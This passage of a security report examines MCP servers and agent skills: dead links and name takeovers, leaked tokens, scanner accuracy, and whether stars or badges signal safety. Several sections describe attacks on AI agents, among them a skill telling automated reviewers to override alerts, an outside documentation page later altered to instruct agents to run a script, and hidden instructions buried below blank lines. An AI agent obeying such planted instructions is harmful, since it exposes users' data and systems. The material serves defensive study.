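Li and Gao looked for the same weakness among MCP servers in mid-2025. They collected 67,057 servers from six registries, including npm and Smithery, but checked links only for the 52,539 in the four MCP directories. They tested whether each link worked, then queried GitHub to see whether the account in the link still existed.

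| Directory | Dead links | Servers whose deleted account's name looked free | Servers whose renamed account's old name looked free |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 6.75% | 111 | 98 |
| MCP Market | 3.30% | 95 | 50 |
| MCP Store | 0.18% | 5 | 155 |
| Pulse MCP | 0.14% | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1,379 links | 212 | 304 |

MCP Store had almost no dead links, but it had the most servers whose old GitHub name someone else could claim. The links to those servers still worked because GitHub redirected them, so a registry that removes only broken links would keep these entries. Users should compare the address in the registry with the one their browser ends up on. If they differ, the install command should use the new address.

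In another 139 of the 304 renamed cases, somebody had submitted a server of the same name from the new account. The directories then listed both, and a user could easily pick the one with the old address.

The 516 claimable cases, about 1% of the servers, are closer to a maximum than a minimum. Li and Gao inferred that a name was free when GitHub showed no account with that name. They didn't try to register it or check whether GitHub had retired the repository's name, as Holzbauer and colleagues later did. Some accounts may also have been within the 90-day waiting period, and some servers may have been counted more than once because a server can appear in several directories.

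An attacker can change an extension that is still maintained if its owner publishes a working credential. The directory mcp.so lets developers show an example configuration, and its template has a space for a GitHub access token. Some developers misunderstood this and pasted in their own. Among 5,659 configurations, Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens, five of which were still valid in July 2025. Such a token can give write access to the owner's public repositories, so anyone who copied it could have changed the server's code in its original repository.

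The researchers sent mcp.so a list of the affected servers and received no reply. When they repeated the search, only one token remained, and it had expired, so either the directory or the owners had acted. There is no record of similar action on the claimable names.

### How common dead links are

Dead links are frequent enough that anyone browsing a registry will meet them, although the available counts measure different things.

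| Catalogue | Date | Listings with a link | No longer found | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four MCP directories | June–July 2025 | 52,539 | 1,379 | 2.6% | Li and Gao |
| Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory | March 2026 | 112,631 | 21,800 | 19.4% | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| Official MCP Registry | August 2026 | 17,190 | 2,548 | 14.8% | *Same Name, Different Server* |

The figure for skills is high partly because it counts missing files as well as missing repositories. An author who moves a skill to another folder breaks its listing, which inconveniences users but leaves no abandoned repository for a stranger to claim. Holzbauer and colleagues also found 188 repositories that had become private or required a login.

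The 2,548 dead links in the official registry are more surprising, since the registry was less than a year old when *Same Name, Different Server* counted them. A dead link doesn't necessarily mean an abandoned server, because GitHub shows outsiders the same "not found" page for a private repository as for a deleted one, and a company may have made its code private while still running the server. The census did not test how many of the account names were available to register.

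The effect of a dead link on users also depends on the registry. On Skills.sh, a takeover changes what people install. In the official registry, the repository link usually serves only people who want to read the source. If that link is dead, the server may still install normally, but outsiders can't check its source. A stranger who claims the address could post harmless-looking code for reviewers while the package contains something else. Cautious users should treat a server with a dead source link as one without published source.

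### Maintenance of Claude Code plugins

The most detailed evidence on whether developers return to their extensions comes from Hereiz and colleagues, who examined the change history of 1,926 repositories with Claude Code plugin marketplaces. The results seem reassuring. The median repository had 13 commits that touched a plugin, and only 115 repositories (6.0%) had just one such commit. Monthly activity grew 8.8-fold between October 2025, when Anthropic launched the plugin system, and March 2026.

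But much of that growth came from new projects. Developers created 84.5% of the repositories after the launch, and more than half of all repositories in the last three months of the study. Commits in March to a repository created in February show only that its author was still interested after a month. Hereiz and colleagues cite research on older software that found fewer than half of projects survived five years. They also excluded repositories with fewer than ten stars, which made up 81.7% of those they found and probably include most of the abandoned ones.

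The type of commit matters as well. Upkeep tasks, which developers label "chore", made up 21.0% of commits, and Hereiz and colleagues take this as a sign that developers do come back. But 51 of the 80 upkeep commits they read only raised a version number. Fixes made up another 25.8% of all commits, close to the 27% in conventional open-source projects. About half of the fixes they read corrected wrong text in instructions, such as a reference to a tool that doesn't exist. These corrections are real maintenance because an agent acts on the text, but they are weak evidence that anyone would respond to a security report.

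Commits have also become easy to produce. Claude co-authored 34.9% of them, so a busy commit history is weaker evidence than it used to be that a person is paying attention to the extension.

### Telling a finished project from an abandoned one

An extension that hasn't been updated for a long time may be finished. If receipt-sorter consisted only of instructions for arranging a spreadsheet, Alice might have no reason to update it for years. The same lack of updates is worrying in a networked MCP server with forty dependencies, because the software it works with keeps changing. For example, a server that pins version 2.2.0 of the TypeScript SDK's server package and has had no release since October 2026 still contains the flaw that can send one client's answers to another.

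The date of the last commit is weak evidence of abandonment without knowledge of how much maintenance the extension needs. It also does not currently distinguish extensions, since half the repositories in the official registry's census had changed within the previous 16 days. In that census, servers with a change in the past 180 days were no less likely than others to have a severe finding, while those in archived repositories had about 1.5 times the odds of one.

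A recent commit may not reach the user. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp package* (2026) describes a flaw in a small Python MCP server whose developer had fixed it in the repository but not yet released the fix as a package. Anyone installing the package still got the flaw, despite the prompt fix in the repository. For packages, the date and contents of the latest release on npm or PyPI are more useful than the latest commit.

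An archived repository is a clearer sign of abandonment because the owner has to choose the setting, and GitHub displays a notice at the top of the page. Nobody can add a fix there while it remains archived. The owner may have moved the project, so it is worth checking the notice and the README file for a successor. Archiving alone doesn't let a stranger claim the repository's address, because the owner still has the account. In that respect, an archived project is safer than one whose author deleted everything. Many owners who lose interest never archive their repositories, so an unarchived project may also be abandoned.

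Unanswered security reports are the most direct evidence that flaws will stay unfixed. Users can search a repository's issues for "security", "vulnerability" or a CVE number and see whether a maintainer replied. An unanswered report from last week is too recent to count as evidence, since maintainers of MCP servers who fixed a reported flaw took 37 days on average. A report that has had no reply for six months, while the flaw can still be exploited, is a good reason to choose another extension. Unanswered feature requests are much weaker evidence, because a maintainer may consider the project complete.

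Outdated dependencies are a weaker sign of abandonment than they might seem, because ClawHub authors rarely fix them even when they publish new versions. They still matter because of the flaws they contain. A small extension without dependencies can safely go without updates for much longer than one that uses a three-year-old library to parse files from strangers.

A change of owner calls for the most caution. It may be a harmless change of name, a transfer to a company, a sale or a hijacking. An announcement by the old owner, ideally on a website or account that predates the change, is good evidence of an orderly handover, but the new owner may still be untrustworthy, as the event-stream case showed. If there is no announcement, the user can check when the current account and repository were created. An attacker can copy the old owner's commits, with their original dates, into a new repository,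 but GitHub records when that repository was created. If that date is later than the registry listing, the repository cannot be the one the registry first listed.

An abandoned extension can still be useful. Suppose Alice has archived receipt-sorter, which has a short script and uses the vulnerable version of fontmap. A user who can read the script could keep a private copy, switch it to the repaired version of fontmap and continue using it. That user would then have to maintain the copy and watch for new advisories. For a large server with access to email or a company database, few people will want to do this, and a maintained alternative is the better choice.

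## Reading a security scan of an extension

Someone comparing two maintained extensions will often find a scan result beside each, usually a short verdict such as "pass", "suspicious" or "malicious". Unlike dependency scanners, these scanners examine the extension's own scripts and instructions. Some look for security flaws, some for malicious content and some for both, and a one-word verdict rarely shows which.

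### How the scanners work

Many scanners use pattern rules, which match text that often accompanies a problem. One rule might match any line that passes a variable to the command shell. In receipt-sorter, it would match the line of extract.py that builds a command from a receipt's file name, which is a real flaw. It would still match that line if the author had checked the name earlier, because the rule covers only that line.

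VirusTotal, a Google service, runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, which mainly compare them with known malware. This works well against a password stealer copied from elsewhere. But a coding mistake isn't malware, so a clean result is almost no evidence that a script is well written.

A language model can review the skill's prose as well as its code and compare both with the stated purpose. It might flag a receipt sorter that uploads the finished spreadsheet, because sorting receipts doesn't require an upload. But the skill's author writes most of what the model reads, and so can try to influence the review. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes a skill whose author used the last line to assure automated reviewers that it was safe and tell them to override any alerts.

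ClawHub uses all three methods. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), it runs VirusTotal, a set of pattern rules, and SkillSpector, which uses rules and a language model to look for problems such as excessive privileges and data theft. Another program, ClawScan, combines the results with information about the skill's origin and moderation history into one verdict. A user who reads only that verdict can't tell whether it is based on known malware or on broad permissions, so the separate results are worth opening.

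The difference between "suspicious" and "malicious" also matters. Xiong and Zhang counted 22,862 ClawHub listings that the language-model scanner had labelled "suspicious" and one that it had labelled "malicious". VirusTotal had labelled 4,643 "suspicious" and 210 "malicious". If a report combines the two labels into a count of "malicious skills", most of that count will be listings that were only labelled suspicious.

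### How often a matched pattern is a real flaw

Kraishan could fetch code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in *Same Name, Different Server*, the August 2026 census of the official MCP Registry. A scanner checked at most 40 files per repository against 31 patterns. It flagged 15.2% of the servers for at least one problem and 11.1% for a high-severity one.

Kraishan labelled 294 alerts by hand, 42 for each of seven types of problem, along with 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Of the alerts, 165 were correct, a precision of 0.56. The precision for each type is more useful than this overall figure because it ranges from 0.17 to 0.93.

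| Type of flaw | Precision | Servers flagged | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 0.93 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Passing a caller's access token on to another service | 0.79 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Accepting network connections without proper access control | 0.71 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Fetching web addresses without checking them | 0.71 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 0.38 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
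| Broader permissions than the server needs | 0.24 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Command injection (outside input reaches the shell) | 0.17 | 1.06% | 0.18% |

A missing version number is visible in a single line, so a pattern can detect it reliably. Command injection depends on where a value comes from and what happens to it before it reaches the shell, which a pattern can't trace. A person, or at least a tool that traces data through the program, has to check these alerts. The ClawHub researchers had much the same difficulty with alerts about dangerous code paths and confirmed only 37.1% of them.

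The correction in the last column multiplies the share of servers flagged by the precision. For command injection, the scanner flagged 152 of 14,353 servers, or 1.06%. Only 7 of the 42 alerts that Kraishan checked were correct, a precision of 0.17, so the corrected share is

1.06% × 0.17 = 0.18%,

or about 25 servers. The raw count was therefore about six times too high. Forty-two alerts make a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the corrected share runs from 0.09% to 0.32%. Applied to all the high-severity types, the correction lowers 11.1% to roughly 7.6%. Most of what remains is servers that accept network connections too freely, often because the developer kept a permissive default.

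The overall precision of 0.56 weights every type equally, although more than half of the flags in the table concern network access. Weighting each type by the number of servers flagged gives about 0.68. Neither average helps much in judging a single alert, for which the precision of its type is more useful.

Kraishan labelled every case alone, so there is no way to know how often a second expert would have disagreed. Undecidable cases counted as false alarms, which would make the precision too low.

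The scanner's misses may matter more than the study suggests. Two of the 120 files without an alert contained a real flaw. Kraishan treats this miss rate of 1.7% per file as small, but the census covered 248,817 files. If the 120 were typical, the scanner missed flaws in about 4,100 files, not far below the 4,719 alerts it produced. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the corrected shares could be well below the true ones.

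These figures all concern flaws. Using patterns, the scanner also searched for one sign of malice, hidden instructions to the model in a tool's description, and found none in the 14,353 servers. This suggests that crude attacks of this kind are very rare in the official registry. It is much weaker evidence against subtle ones, because a hostile instruction can use ordinary words that no pattern covers.

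### Disagreement among marketplaces and scanners

In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues collected the scan results that three marketplaces publish for their skills. The marketplaces' scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. To test whether ClawHub's rate was higher because it attracts far worse skills, the researchers ran the same two scanners, Cisco's Skill Scanner and their own review with the language model GPT-5.3, on skills from both ClawHub and Skills.sh.

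| Scanner | ClawHub skills flagged | Skills.sh skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.3 review | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% | not used |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | not used |
| Agent Trust Hub | not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | not used | 3.8% |

Cisco's scanner flagged almost the same share of skills on ClawHub and SkillsDirectory, and the GPT-5.3 review flagged a moderately higher share on ClawHub. ClawHub's skills may be somewhat riskier, but most of the gap between 46.8% and 23.0% seems to come from the choice of scanners. A user therefore can't infer from SkillsDirectory's lower rate that a skill there is safer.

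Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 72% of those had a flag from only one scanner, and just 33 had flags from all five. On ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang found that the three scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 listings they all covered. Their counts also imply that VirusTotal flagged about 8% of listings by the middle of the year, compared with 36% in March. The registry had grown several-fold by then, and the two studies may have interpreted VirusTotal's labels differently, so a flag rate is of little use without a date and a definition of what counts as flagged.

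Xiong and Zhang also audited a sample of the verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of skills deserving a flag that the scanner flagged, and specificity is the share of the other skills that it did not flag.

| ClawHub scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model review | 67.4% | 61.1% | 81.3% |
| Pattern rules | 74.8% | 21.7% | 95.4% |

The pattern rules raised few false alarms but missed nearly four in five of the skills that should have been flagged. VirusTotal had the lowest precision, at 50.7%. The intervals for the other two overlap, so the audit doesn't show which is more precise.

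The auditors must have accepted flags for problems broader than malice, such as risky permissions or careless code, so 67.4% is not the chance that a flagged skill is malicious. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table, precision can be that high only if about 39% of all listings deserve a flag, and the row for pattern rules gives the same figure. No estimate of the share of malicious listings is close to 39%.

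Many of these flags probably reflect a skill's exposure, meaning how much damage it could do with the access it uses, rather than a flaw or malice. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scored 6,309 skills separately for exposure and for signs of malicious intent. About one in twenty received a threat verdict, while a quarter had serious exposure. Half showed evidence that they can run shell commands, and 13% that they can reach credentials. A skill that deploys websites has to do both, so a scanner that treats these abilities as warning signs will flag it even if its author is honest and careful.

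The ability list in a scan report is still worth reading, because the author's declaration is often missing or incomplete. Of 6,061 skills with a readable header, 770 listed the tools they use, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. The declaration also doesn't restrict the skill. In at least one major agent, it only turns off confirmation prompts for the tools it names.

### Fifteen suspicious cases out of 2,887

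A skill that reads cloud credentials looks alarming on its own but normal in the repository of a program that manages cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many alerts such context would explain. They started with 8,153 pairings of a skill and a repository that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 review had flagged. They drew 3,000 at random and could copy 2,887 of the repositories. A language model then compared each skill with the project's README file and some of its code, and judged whether the repository itself looked malicious. Only 15 pairings (0.52%) remained suspicious.

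This is good evidence that many flagged skills do what their surrounding project suggests they should, but it doesn't measure how many are malicious. The final test was whether the repository looked suspicious, and an attacker can write an innocent README and matching code. The model's input was capped, to save money, at 200 lines from the SKILL.md and README files and 100 lines from each of up to three other files. The sample excluded ClawHub because its skills have no repository context, so the result can't show that ClawHub's 46.8% consists of false alarms.

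Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them benign. If 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.85^18), so this check can't rule out that a sizeable minority are malicious.

The study also gives each pairing a context score, and 30% of that score comes from the repository's popularity, age, size and activity. This assumes that older and more popular projects are safer, which is part of what a user would want to find out. A malicious skill would also score higher if an attacker got it accepted into a popular repository. The effect on the 15 cases seems small, however. They averaged 41.1 on this part of the score, compared with 42.9 for the whole sample, and the gap was much larger for how well the skill matched the code (51.5 and 65.2). The assumption matters more for the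 study's finding that 48.3% of the flagged pairings have strong support from their repository, because that category depends directly on the combined score.

Context is even less useful for judging whether a skill is vulnerable. If extract.py passes unchecked file names to the shell, an attacker can exploit it as easily in a well-documented project as in an obscure one.

### Why published rates differ

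The available estimates range from less than 1% to 86%. According to Kraishan, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. The 833 vulnerable servers that Li and Gao found are 1.2% of all the servers they collected, or 1.6% of those in the four directories. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports a critical security issue in 13.4% of 3,984 skills and, separately, 76 confirmed malicious payloads.

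| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python MCP servers | Any weakness found by automated analysis | 86.0% |
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers | High-severity flaws, raw and corrected | 11.1%, about 7.6% |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 MCP servers | General vulnerabilities | 7.2% |
| Li and Gao | 52,539 to 67,057 MCP servers | Flaws judged exploitable | 1.2% to 1.6% |
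| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills | Flaws and signs of malice together | 26.1% |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | Critical issues of any kind | 13.4% |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | Confirmed malicious payloads | About 1.9% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills | Automated threat verdicts | About 5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills | Malice confirmed by two researchers | 0.16% |

Much of the spread comes from different standards of proof. In the same set of skills, Snyk found critical issues in 13.4% and confirmed malice in about 1.9%. Liu and colleagues applied a stricter standard, using a sandbox test and manual review, and confirmed malice in only 0.16%.

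The high-severity total also depends on which problems a scanner looks for. Leaving network access out of Kraishan's patterns would remove most of that total. Hasan's 7.2% and Kraishan's 7.6% are probably close by coincidence, because the two studies used different detectors and definitions. Kraishan argues that raw rates from different scanners aren't comparable unless each study has measured its precision for every type of alert, and the command injection example supports this.

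Because malicious skills are rare, most of a scanner's flags may also be wrong. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (both figures are invented), and that one skill in 630 is malicious, as Liu and colleagues found. Among 63,000 skills, 100 are malicious. The scanner flags 90 of them and 3,145 harmless ones, so fewer than 3% of its flags are right. The skills that pass include 10 malicious ones, about one in 6,000. A skill that passes is therefore roughly a tenth as likely to be malicious as an unscanned one, as long as attackers haven't adapted to the scanner.

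### Malicious skills that pass

Attackers do adapt, as Air Security showed in June 2026 by changing an outside page after its skill had passed review. The skill offered to build a web page for a brand using Stitch, a design tool from Google. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) found no malicious line in the skill's file. The file told the agent to treat an outside documentation page as authoritative, install what was needed and not trouble the user with technical details. Those instructions would be sensible for a new tool, and the only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which was on a domain owned by Air Security rather than Google.

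The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanners Air Security tried, including those of Cisco, NVIDIA and Skills.sh, analysed only the files in the package. At that point, the link still led to Google's genuine documentation. The linked page later contained instructions for agents to run a harmless script that only sent back the user's email address, so that Air Security could count the agents it had reached.

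The figure of about 26,000 agents comes from Air Security, as do the claims that some belonged to corporate accounts and that the company could have taken full control of all of them. Nobody has independently confirmed these claims, and Air Security was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The evidence for the method is stronger. Hoppe traced the submission and its review on GitHub, and the file was still online in September. Three weeks before the demonstration, the security company Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on Skills.sh. It pointed out that a scanner examines a fixed package, while an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes.

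Real attackers have had similar success. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) relays a November report, also from Air Security, about imitations of popular coding skills that installed a password stealer. One of them was still listed on Skills.sh with three audits, all marked "PASS". These skills included the malicious file itself, next to a genuine, validly signed program that loaded it, so the outside-link trick doesn't explain this failure.

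VirusTotal classed 6,637 of the 35,878 skills submitted to its service (18.5%) as malicious. Submitted files aren't a random sample of what registries offer, so this percentage is a poor estimate of the risk of a typical installation. Of the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code. The harmful part was an instruction in ordinary language, which someone reading the files could usually see. Only 90 of the malicious skills (1.4%) hid the instruction, for instance below hundreds of blank lines or in a comment that web pages don't display. To catch these, a reviewer has to open the raw file and scroll to the end.

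Scanners have most trouble with attacks written as instructions to the agent. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones. The researchers generated most of the malicious skills themselves and confirmed them in a sandbox, and they assumed the popular skills were benign. The strongest scanner built for skills caught 98.4% of attacks in code but did far worse on attacks written as instructions. Some tools designed for other purposes flagged too many benign skills, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000.

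The scanners' ranking depended heavily on the test set. VirusTotal came near the bottom on one set and first on malicious skills collected from real registries, and the share it caught differed by 66 percentage points between the two. Two accounts had published 81% of the malicious skills from real registries, mostly for a single campaign, so a tool that recognised that campaign scored very well. A vendor's claim to detect 98% of malicious skills is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attacks were in the test. The benchmark is also biased, because a language model wrote most of its attacks and real attackers may choose different ones.

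To check for missed threats, Pandey and colleagues drew 140 skills at random from those their scan had rated benign, read every file and found no threat. With 95% confidence, that puts the share of benign-rated skills that contain a threat below about 2.1%. The result is reassuring about ordinary skills but is only weak evidence that the scan works. At Liu and colleagues' rate of one malicious skill in 630, a random sample of 140 unscanned skills would contain no malicious ones four times out of five.

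### Working through one scan report

Suppose the registry page for receipt-sorter shows "suspicious" from a language-model review, a clean VirusTotal result and a passed audit from March. According to the details, the review flagged the script because it runs shell commands containing file names. This alert is about a flaw, and alerts of this type are often wrong, so someone has to read the flagged line. Here the script does use the names unchecked, so the alert is correct, and the clean VirusTotal result doesn't change that.

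If the alert had been for malicious code, the user would look for a line that sends data out or downloads something, then ask where the data goes and whether sorting receipts requires the transfer. Confirmed credential theft is reason to reject the skill at once, but if the scan finds a flaw in a skill written in good faith, the user may choose to report it and wait for a fix.

A "pass" applies only to the version audited in March, so the user should compare that version with the one on offer. The user should also check the raw SKILL.md for outside pages the agent is to consult, and confirm that each address matches the one given on the official site of the product it claims to document. If the agent is to follow installation instructions from one of these pages, the scan probably did not cover what it will install, and the user should treat that software as unscanned.

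## What stars, downloads and verification badges say about security

Next to a scan result, a registry page often shows an extension's downloads, installs or GitHub stars, and sometimes a "verified" badge. Any GitHub user can star a repository with one click. Popularity protects the next user only if somebody examines the code or watches what it does, reports any problem they find, and gets the maintainer to release a fix. The usual argument for trusting popular software is that with more users, more people might notice a problem. But users of an agent extension can easily all skip examining it, because the agent reads the instructions and runs the scripts for them.

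### What the numbers count

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, point out that people star a repository to bookmark it, show approval or support the maintainer. None of these reasons requires having used the software. Stars also apply to a whole repository, so an MCP server inside a well-known product's repository shows all of that product's stars.

Downloads are closer to actual use, but they count installations. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, gives the example of someone adding a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. Someone who does this every day adds a download each time, while someone who installs the server once and uses it for a year adds only one. Remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots may not add any. The researchers could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers (19.9%) to download figures from npm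 or PyPI, so most MCP servers have no such count to consult.

### Stars and flaws in the official MCP Registry

*Same Name, Different Server*, the August 2026 census, includes the largest test of stars as a sign of security. Kraishan compared the number of stars for 14,353 servers with the number of alerts from the pattern scanner. The rank correlation was 0.008, on a scale from −1 to 1 where unrelated rankings score 0. Servers with more stars therefore had practically no tendency to have more or fewer alerts.

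Kraishan also sorted the servers by number of stars and divided them into ten equal groups. The share with a high-severity alert was 18.6% in the second-lowest group and 7.5% in the top group, compared with 11.1% overall. It fell in the middle groups and rose again in the eighth and ninth. Kraishan suggests that servers in the second-lowest group may be visible enough to attract users but not reviewers.

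That explanation can't be right, because 7,156 of the servers have no stars. They fill the bottom four groups and nearly all of the fifth, so the first and second groups are equally popular. Yet the published odds ratio implies that only about 10.7% of the first group had a high-severity alert. Something other than stars must account for the difference, perhaps the order in which the tied servers were listed. The low figure for the top group is more informative, since those servers do have more stars than the rest. Even there, about one server in 13 had a high-severity alert.

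Kraishan fitted a logistic regression to separate popularity from other properties. The regression estimates how each property changes the odds of a high-severity alert when the others stay the same. The odds are the chance of such an alert divided by the chance of no such alert, so a 10% chance means odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11.

| Property of the server | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
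|---|---|---|
| Stars, for each 2.7-fold increase | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Files scanned, for each 2.7-fold increase | 1.94 | 1.81 to 2.09 |
| Age of the repository, for each 2.7-fold increase | 1.38 | 1.29 to 1.48 |
| Archived repository | 1.52 | 1.05 to 2.21 |
| Change in the past 180 days | 1.22 | 0.89 to 1.68 |
| Has a licence | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.19 |

The intervals for recent changes and for licences include 1, so there is no good evidence that either makes a difference. Stars do, once the model takes size and age into account. The model uses the natural logarithm of one plus the number of stars, which is 0 for a server without stars and about 6.9 for a server with 1,000. The odds for the 1,000-star server are therefore

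0.78^6.9 ≈ 0.18

times those of an otherwise identical server without stars. If the server without stars has a 10% chance of an alert, the one with 1,000 stars has a chance of about 2%.

The popular server is rarely identical in other respects, however. Suppose it has 39 files and the other has 3. The model adds one to these counts too, so this is a tenfold difference, with a logarithm of about 2.3. It multiplies the odds by

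1.94^2.3 ≈ 4.6.

Together, the two effects multiply the popular server's odds of an alert by 0.18 × 4.6, or about 0.83. Its chance of an alert is then 8.4%, only slightly below the 10% for the small server with no stars. If the small server has one file and the popular one has 40, the most the scanner fetched from any repository, size multiplies the odds by about 7.4. That outweighs the effect of 1,000 stars and makes the popular server more likely to get an alert.

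The same cancellation explains why the raw correlation is almost zero but the adjusted effect is not. Popular servers tend to have more code, which gives the scanner more chances to find something. The invented figures below show how this can hide a real difference.

| | No stars | Many stars |
|---|---|---|
| Small servers with an alert | 8% | 5% |
| Large servers with an alert | 20% | 13% |
| Share of servers that are large | 25% | 75% |
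| All servers with an alert | 11% | 11% |

In this example, the starred servers do better at either size, but so many of them are large that the totals are equal. Age may hide part of the effect in the same way, because older repositories have had more time to collect stars and also had more alerts.

The adjusted figure is the relevant one for someone choosing between two servers of similar size and age, and it favours the server with more stars. But it may exaggerate the benefit. In a repository with hundreds of files, the scanner checked only the first 40 it selected and missed any flaws in the rest. If the most popular servers are often that large, some of them look cleaner than they are. The figure is also based on the scanner's raw alerts, many of which are wrong, and the estimate for 1,000 stars relies on a formula fitted mainly to servers with very few stars.

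Together, the six properties, which include a server's stars, size, age, licence and maintenance status, predict little about its flaws. The model's pseudo-R² is 0.05, where 0 means it does no better than giving every server the same average chance of a flaw, and values near 1 mean almost perfect prediction. Pseudo-R² is usually lower than the R² of an ordinary regression, but 0.05 is still weak.

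The communication method listed in a server's registry entry was more informative than its stars. Of the 308 servers that declared SSE, an older and now deprecated way of communicating over a network, 44.2% had a high-severity alert, compared with 12.3% of servers using the current method and 9.3% of those that listed no network address. Kraishan suggests that SSE probably marks older and less maintained code. Servers built for a network are also more likely to trigger the scanner's high-severity alerts, because most of those alerts concern careless network access. Either way, a server that still offers only SSE deserves a closer look, however many stars it has.

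### TrendAI's comparison of flawed servers

For *Stars Don't Save You*, the security company TrendAI collected data on 9,695 MCP servers from GitHub and three other directories between November 2025 and March 2026. An earlier automated analysis, with some manual checks, had found problems in 5,832 of them. TrendAI set aside 3,573 servers whose only problem was a lack of authentication, which left 2,259 servers with a total of 4,982 issues.

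TrendAI compared the average number of issues per server across levels of popularity, from no stars to 50 or more, and found little difference. The averages were also similar at most levels of activity, measured by the number of commits. Repositories with no commits of their own had the highest average, which TrendAI attributes to copies that inherited flaws from the original. Servers with a verification badge had nearly as many issues as those without one.

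These averages seem to cover only the 2,259 affected servers, since TrendAI introduces the comparison as one of "servers affected by security issues". If so, they can't show whether popular servers are less likely to have flaws. Suppose 100 of 1,000 popular servers and 400 of 1,000 obscure ones have flaws, with two flaws in each affected server. Both groups would average two flaws per affected server, although an obscure server would be four times as likely to have a flaw. To test whether popularity predicts flaws, TrendAI would need to report the share of all servers affected at each popularity level.

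The study supports TrendAI's more modest conclusion that popularity, activity and badges don't guarantee that a server is free of serious flaws. A few counterexamples are enough to show this. One developer had published several popular servers, some with up to 1,000 stars. One of that developer's servers, with more than 100 stars, passed input from the agent straight to a Python function that runs whatever code it receives. TrendAI also found 77 issues in seven servers from a commercial vendor whose software connects companies to their financial and personnel databases. Some of these issues let an attacker alter database queries.

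The result for badges is unsurprising because, as TrendAI notes, directories award them for different things, including code inspection, proof of ownership, and popularity or recent activity. TrendAI didn't compare how often verified and unverified listings turn out to be impostors, which would be a fair test of a badge for proven ownership. A badge that depends on stars and visitors adds little information beyond the star count.

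TrendAI also has a commercial interest in the result. Its article ends by recommending a type of product it sells, which inspects the traffic between agents and MCP servers. The argument for buying such products is stronger if customers can't judge a server by its page. The counterexamples are still real, but this interest is a reason to be careful with the headline.

### Flaws and malice in popular skills

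For skills, the evidence on flaws comes mainly from ClawHub. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit the 2,500 most-downloaded skills there in March 2026. The model marked 30.4% of them as having potential risks, approved 59.8% with minor findings and approved 9.9% with no findings. The researchers then split the skills into 25 groups of 100 by download rank. The share with potential risks was between about 20% and 35% in every group, roughly the spread that chance alone would produce in groups of that size.

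Within the top 2,500, download rank did not predict the audit result. The researchers also say that popular skills have risks comparable to those of obscure ones, but they audited no obscure ones. Their claim that over 90% of popular skills failed the audit is misleading because it counts every skill approved with minor findings as a failure. A single model, Nex-N1, audited all 2,500 skills. When the researchers tried eight models on the 20 most popular skills, Nex-N1 flagged potential risks in 10% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 45%.

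*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* has better evidence, because people read the code to confirm the flaws it reports. The researchers found 381 ClawHub skills with at least one confirmed problem, such as an exploitable script or a reachable flaw in a dependency. Six months later, 83% of these were still listed, and users had downloaded the 381 skills 529,181 times. The median flawed skill had 1,154 downloads, compared with 1,041 for all skills. Of the flawed skills, 13.6% were among the most-downloaded tenth of all skills, somewhat more than the 10% expected if flaws and downloads were unrelated.

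The difference remains small among skills that contain code. A randomly chosen skill with a confirmed flaw would have more downloads than a randomly chosen unflagged skill about 57% of the time. Automatic copying by mirror sites inflates download counts, but the registry's separate count of installs showed the same pattern. Popular skills may do more and so contain more code that can go wrong, as with MCP servers. The result is too weak to justify avoiding popular skills, but it does not support the idea that users find and remove the flaws.

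The best evidence for popularity as a sign of security is about malicious skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind Snyk's 13.4% figure, compared the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh with every skill ClawHub had ever hosted up to early February.

| What the scanner looked for | Severity | Skills.sh top 100 | ClawHub, all 3,984 |
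|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or deceptive instructions | Critical | 0% | 2.6% |
| Malicious code | Critical | 0% | 5.3% |
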